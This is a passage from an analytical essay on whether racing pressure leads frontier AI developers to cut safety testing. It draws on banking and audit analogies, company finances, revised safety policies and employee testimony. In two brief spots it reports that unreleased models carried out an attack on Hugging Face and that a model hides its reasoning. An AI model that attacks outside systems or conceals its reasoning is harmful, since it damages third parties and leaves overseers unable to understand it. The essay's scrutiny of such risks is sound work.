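Ordinary competition was enough to make the garages neglect a harm to other people, because their customers wanted them to, even though no garage was trying to win the whole market. Applied to AI, this means developers' risk could exceed the social benchmark even if coming first paid hardly any more than coming second.

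The garages resemble AI auditors even more than they resemble developers. If a developer can choose who tests its models and switch after a bad report, competition between auditors could make audits less strict. The White House accord relies partly on external audits, so it matters who chooses the auditors. An auditor assigned by a regulator would risk less by reporting a bad result.

### Banks with less to lose

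Banking provides the closest test of whether an established firm is more careful when it has a valuable business to protect. Banks can fail, their owners have limited liability, and governments insure most deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank, so it can take large risks without paying much more for its funds.

In "Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking" (1990), Michael Keeley tested the role of franchise value. For decades, American law had protected banks by restricting where they could open branches and how much interest they could pay depositors. As these limits loosened, competition grew and a banking licence became less valuable. Keeley studied large American banks between 1970 and 1986, and measured each bank's market power by the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets.

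Banks with a higher ratio kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were less likely to fail. Keeley concluded that competition had eroded franchise value and led banks to take more risk. But a well-run bank tends to have both a high market value and a low risk of failure, so the connection could partly reflect good management.

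John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued the reverse in "The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited" (2005). A bank with little competition charges more for loans, and higher interest can lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and can choose between a safe project that returns $120 million and a risky one that has an even chance of returning $130 million or nothing.

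| Interest rate on the loan | Company's profit from the safe project ($ million) | Company's expected profit from the risky project ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 5 | 7.5 |

The company chooses the safe project if it borrows at 5 percent interest, but the risky one at 15 percent, because it would then keep little of the safe project's return and the bank would bear most of the loss if the risky project failed. More competition between banks would lower the interest rate and make the loans safer.

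Later work partly supports both arguments. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) pointed out that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from the borrowers who repay, leaving it less to cover its losses. In their theory, adding competitors can make banks safer at first and then more likely to fail. Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss (2009) examined banks in 23 rich countries. Those with more market power made riskier loans, as Boyd and De Nicolò would predict, but had a lower overall risk of failure, partly because they held more capital.

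The effect of competition also depends on regulation. Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens (2013) compared many countries and found that competition weakened banks more where deposit insurance was generous. That makes sense if insurance lets a bank with little franchise value gamble at someone else's expense. An AI developer that expected a government rescue would be in a similar position.

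Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism has no obvious counterpart in AI, because developers mostly sell a service and don't lend to their customers. The franchise-value argument applies better to AI. But a protected bank could keep most of its profits by staying cautious, whereas much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's value comes from expected future profits that they might lose by slowing down.

### How similar is AI?

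The field studies differ from AI in what competitors stand to gain, who gets hurt and how closely anyone supervises them.

| Setting | Reward for getting ahead | Who else gets hurt | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | More savers' money | Savers in the fund | Financial regulation and public returns |
| Weightlifting | Medals and a better career | Nobody | Detailed rules and referees |
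| Protein structures | More credit, though second place also gets a good share | Scientists who use the results | Peer review and public quality scores |
| Emissions tests | Regular customers | People who breathe the exhaust | Licences and restricted prices |
| Banking | More deposits and loans | Governments, depositors and sometimes other banks | Capital rules, inspections and deposit insurance |
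| Frontier AI | Uncertain, but possibly enormous | Potentially everyone, including rivals | Some legal duties and many voluntary promises |

None of these industries offers a prize on the scale that some AI developers expect, and the experiments don't establish that a far bigger prize has a far bigger effect. They offer at most a few hundred kroner, and most of them change how the prize is divided among finishing places or how many people can win, while the total changes little. A company's decisions also pass through boards, lawyers and investors, any of whom might restrain a reckless manager or push a cautious one to hurry.

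The larger gap in the evidence concerns harm that competitors share. A garage that passes dirty cars doesn't ruin other garages, and a fund that loses money may even help its competitors. The nearest parallel is a banking crisis, in which one bank's failure can bring down others, but governments have long stepped in to stop that. The prospect of an AI disaster that hurt every developer would give each one a reason to be careful that fund managers and garages lack. Yet a developer that expected its rival to cause the disaster anyway might see little point in holding back, as Tan's model shows.

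Fernández Domingos and Han's game could test this if the size of the prize varied between groups and a setback wiped out both players' earnings, whoever caused it. If people took more unsafe steps for a larger prize even then, the finding would be much more relevant to AI than any result from the existing version.

Banks took excessive risks despite inspectors and capital rules, and garages were lenient despite needing a licence. Frontier AI developers face fewer binding rules, so similar incentives might lead them to behave worse than these comparisons suggest. On the other hand, deposit insurance encouraged some of the banks' risk-taking, and AI developers have no formal equivalent.

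People in several of the experiments also had time to learn. Players in Andersson and colleagues' experiment gradually bought somewhat less spread in their results when it didn't help them, but they had many rounds to learn this, and each mistake cost them very little. A developer can learn this way from failed products and small accidents, but not from a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

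## What do AI developers' own decisions show?

AI developers' financial accounts, safety policies and share prospectuses contain plenty of evidence about the risks they take, and their employees have provided more. The evidence is clearest about money. It also shows that developers adjust their safety plans in response to their rivals, but their reasons are harder to establish.

### Betting on future demand

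Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Covering that would take more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. However, contracts for computing power usually run for years, so most of the money isn't due soon, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing by about half each quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion in hand. To meet either total, the company needs its rapid growth to continue.

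OpenAI's spending plans are less firm than they first appeared. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when annualised revenue was about $20 billion. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. That lowers the yearly average from $175 billion to roughly $120 billion, so some of the original commitments were probably easy to change.

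Executives have explained why they risk so much money on AI. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was the bigger risk.

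This reasoning can justify a bet that will probably fail. A company that sees an 80 percent chance of wasting $200 billion should still spend the money if success would leave it more than $800 billion better off.

Pichai and Zuckerberg were defending their spending, so they had reason to stress the danger of spending too little. Pichai also said Google could use the data centres for other products, which makes overbuilding less costly. Still, both companies did spend the money. That is consistent with a belief in a large prize, but fear of dropping out of the leading group would be enough to explain it.

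### Who pays if the bets fail?

Shareholders lose first if AI investments fail, but lenders are taking on more of the risk. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt.

A year later, the Bank estimated that these companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments came to more than $4 trillion. That is the most the companies might have to pay, not the amount they have borrowed, because the total covers leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as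 debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Many of these commitments don't appear as debt in the technology companies' accounts. Suppose a technology company sets up a separate company, which borrows $20 billion to build a data centre. The technology company promises to cover up to $8 billion of the lenders' losses. If demand is lower than expected and the data centre sells for only $7 billion, there is a $13 billion shortfall. The technology company pays $8 billion of it and the lenders lose the remaining $5 billion.

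Losses could then spread to people who never chose to invest in AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, some households are paying more for their loans even while the investments are succeeding.

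Heavy debt can make a firm's owners prefer gambles, but it is a poor explanation for risk-taking by the largest AI companies. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have very profitable businesses to lose, and Anthropic has plenty of cash. Debt may explain risk-taking by the smaller data-centre companies that borrow heavily to serve them.

Financial commitments can also pressure developers to compromise on safety. If Anthropic had to pay its $900.9 billion of commitments in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $7.5 billion a month whether or not its next model was ready. A company with large fixed bills has more to lose from a delay, even if it doesn't care about finishing first.

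### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

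Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. It reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add only a little more by lowering its own safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 safety framework that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

AI developers can each reason soundly and still create a dangerous result together. Suppose one reckless release creates a 10 percent chance of a severe cyberattack, and each further release with weak safeguards adds 1 percentage point. A second developer might consider that increase too small to matter. If five more developers, including the second, reason this way and release their models, the chance rises to 15 percent.

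Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause training or delay new models if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, according to Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress instead. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, describes this as replacing a brake with a document. Kaplan presented the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety.

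The new policy kept a narrower promise, reported by TIME, to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading, and a developer with close rivals can easily conclude that it isn't far enough ahead.

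Qi calls the change a "direct empirical confirmation" that safety commitments break down under competition. The change is good evidence that rivals' behaviour affects Anthropic's policy, since Anthropic gave that reason itself. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the prize. A charity that cared only about preventing a disaster might also see no point in stopping alone, and a company that wants to continue anyway can easily use competition as an excuse.

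### How long do developers test their models?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

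According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference in 2024, and safety staff had just nine days for their work. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Qi cites accounts of managers overruling employees who asked for more time before a release.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people at one company, and the number of days is a crude measure of how much testing was done. If automation makes a test ten times as fast, a company can do in one week what used to take ten. Automation helps most when testers already know what to look for. Discovering an unexpected danger may still take people weeks of experimenting with the model, as the GPT-4 tester's account suggests.

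### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus for its public share sale, where it had to disclose risks to investors, Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. According to EconoTimes, the company also warns that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. These warnings support the assumption, common in models of AI races, that at least some safety work slows a developer down.

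Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company adds that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Because Anthropic has limited liability, victims and governments would bear whatever losses the company and its insurers could not pay.

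Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. Nolan reports a more explicit estimate from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its main business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, the prospectus is some of the best evidence that a developer believes in a large prize, because Anthropic would be telling investors that its business depends on winning it.

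In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, objects that Anthropic counts harm to other people only where it might cost shareholders money. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic is indifferent to such harm, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have little to do with Anthropic. But a Public Risk Statement would be useful, because outsiders have no comparable account of the harms they might bear.

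### What employees say

Several people responsible for safety have resigned in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

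Some employees who have stayed are also concerned. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understand the possible consequences of releasing these models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

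OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Employees know things that outsiders don't, but the most worried ones are the most likely to resign or call a reporter. Silence from the rest is hard to interpret. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason not to damage their company.

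The testimony is better evidence that a danger exists than of what causes it. A researcher can see that a model hides its reasoning, but probably knows less about whether executives want to release it because of competition, debt or confidence in the safeguards.

### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes give up an advantage for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained a huge audience. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

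Anthropic gave up a lot by this decision if Claude could have been the first popular chatbot, although the company was small and might have struggled to serve many customers. It showed less restraint in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, accuses Anthropic's leaders of having given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models.

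Later cases suggest that developers are most careful when a release would be hard to undo or easy to misuse. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years until August to allow more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once it released them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Those organisations could then repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

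Anthropic also delayed pre-training of a new model for more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. A month matters when rivals are only a few months apart. But the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so a company that cared only about profit might have accepted the same delay. Extra tests for a danger that mainly threatens people outside the company would be stronger evidence of concern for the public.

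Withholding a finished model from release is also an ambiguous kind of restraint. It prevents criminals from using the model, but the company's own use can still cause harm. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The company can keep using the model for research, so withholding it may even improve the company's chance of winning the larger prize.

Spending promises are difficult to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI later disbanded the team, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. Total safety budgets would be hard to compare even if companies published them, because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful to customers.

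### Can ownership weaken the profit motive?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual legal structures that are supposed to stop investors' interests from overriding the public's.

OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. A cap can make a gamble less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to earn investors $300 billion, while a rushed plan has a 20 percent chance of earning them $2 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, the rushed plan earns them $400 billion on average. If they can receive at most $1 trillion, that average falls to $200 billion, so they prefer the cautious plan.

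OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with state officials, the directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety matters. But the foundation also received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. It can spend more on good causes if OpenAI wins the race, so it has a reason to care who wins.

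Anthropic separates control from profit further. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through shares that carry no right to profits, and its trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders therefore have little power to demand faster releases, though the company still needs investors' money.

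The main doubt is whether these arrangements would survive a serious conflict. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had full legal authority but too little power over the people the company depended on.

Anthropic's trust has had no comparable public test. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders could also use their votes to resist shareholders who wanted less caution. The structure gives a small group unusual freedom, so its effect on safety depends heavily on what they believe.

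### Could something else explain the hurry?

A developer that believes its safeguards work would test less even if it had no competitors. So would one that thinks more people die with each month of delay because cures arrive later. Rivalry with China is another possible reason to test less. One person can hold several of these motives at once. Amodei, for example, has written that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and also that "building it too fast is reckless".

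Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of human extinction above 10 percent, so optimism about safety is unlikely to explain why he keeps the company in the race. He might instead think that Anthropic's participation makes the outcome slightly better. If its departure would raise the risk from 20 to 21 percent, someone who cared only about human survival would want it to stay. Every developer can believe this about itself, and no outsider can observe what would have happened without it.

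The explanations do lead to different predictions about testing.

| Reason for hurrying | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The prize | Less testing when a close rival is about to release, especially for products whose early customers stay |
| Confidence in safety | Short tests whatever rivals do, and longer ones after an accident |
| Belief in the benefits | The most hurry for uses that help many people, even if they earn little |
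| Rivalry with China | Less testing after Chinese advances than after similar American ones |
| Ordinary haste | Less testing before conferences and other deadlines, even without a close rival |

Qi's theory makes the first prediction more precise. It assumes that two firms' models get better and safer with time, and that the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. With Qi's illustrative numbers, a monopolist releases after 2.4 units of time, while two competing firms release after about 0.7 units if the first gets 60 percent of the market and about 0.4 if it gets 70 percent. If the theory is right, competition will shorten testing most in markets where the first firm to release gets the largest share.

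But a developer may have an innocent reason to shorten testing after a rival's release, since it may have learned from that release, as in Choi and colleagues' model. Cases in which a developer cuts testing before the rival's model comes out are more revealing, because the developer can't have learned from the release yet. The GPT-4o case is one of these if the Journal's account is right, although developers also set ordinary deadlines around conferences.

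No published study appears to have measured whether developers test less in response to rivals. Qi lists predictions but supports them with selected examples. One prediction is that releases should come in clusters. As an example, Qi cites four frontier models that came out "within six days" in November 2025, but by Qi's own dates the first release began on 12 November and the last came on 24 November.

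By a rough calculation, if four developers each released one model on a random day every quarter, the chance of all four releases in a given quarter falling within 12 days of one another would be about 1 in 120. The chance of this happening at least once in three years would be about 9 percent. Counting more developers or allowing for the industry's habit of releasing products before the end of the year would raise that chance.

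Qi's other example is the shrinking time between OpenAI's model releases, from 29 months (GPT-3 to GPT-3.5) to four months (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4). This is a poor test of competition because the dates cover only one company and end before most of its current rivals had released a competing chatbot.

A proper test would need the date each model was ready for evaluation, how long its developer planned to test it, and how long the testing lasted. Embedded evaluators could record all three. If testing times typically varied by about ten days, comparing 20 releases with an imminent rival release and 20 without one would be enough to measure the difference in average testing time to within about six days.
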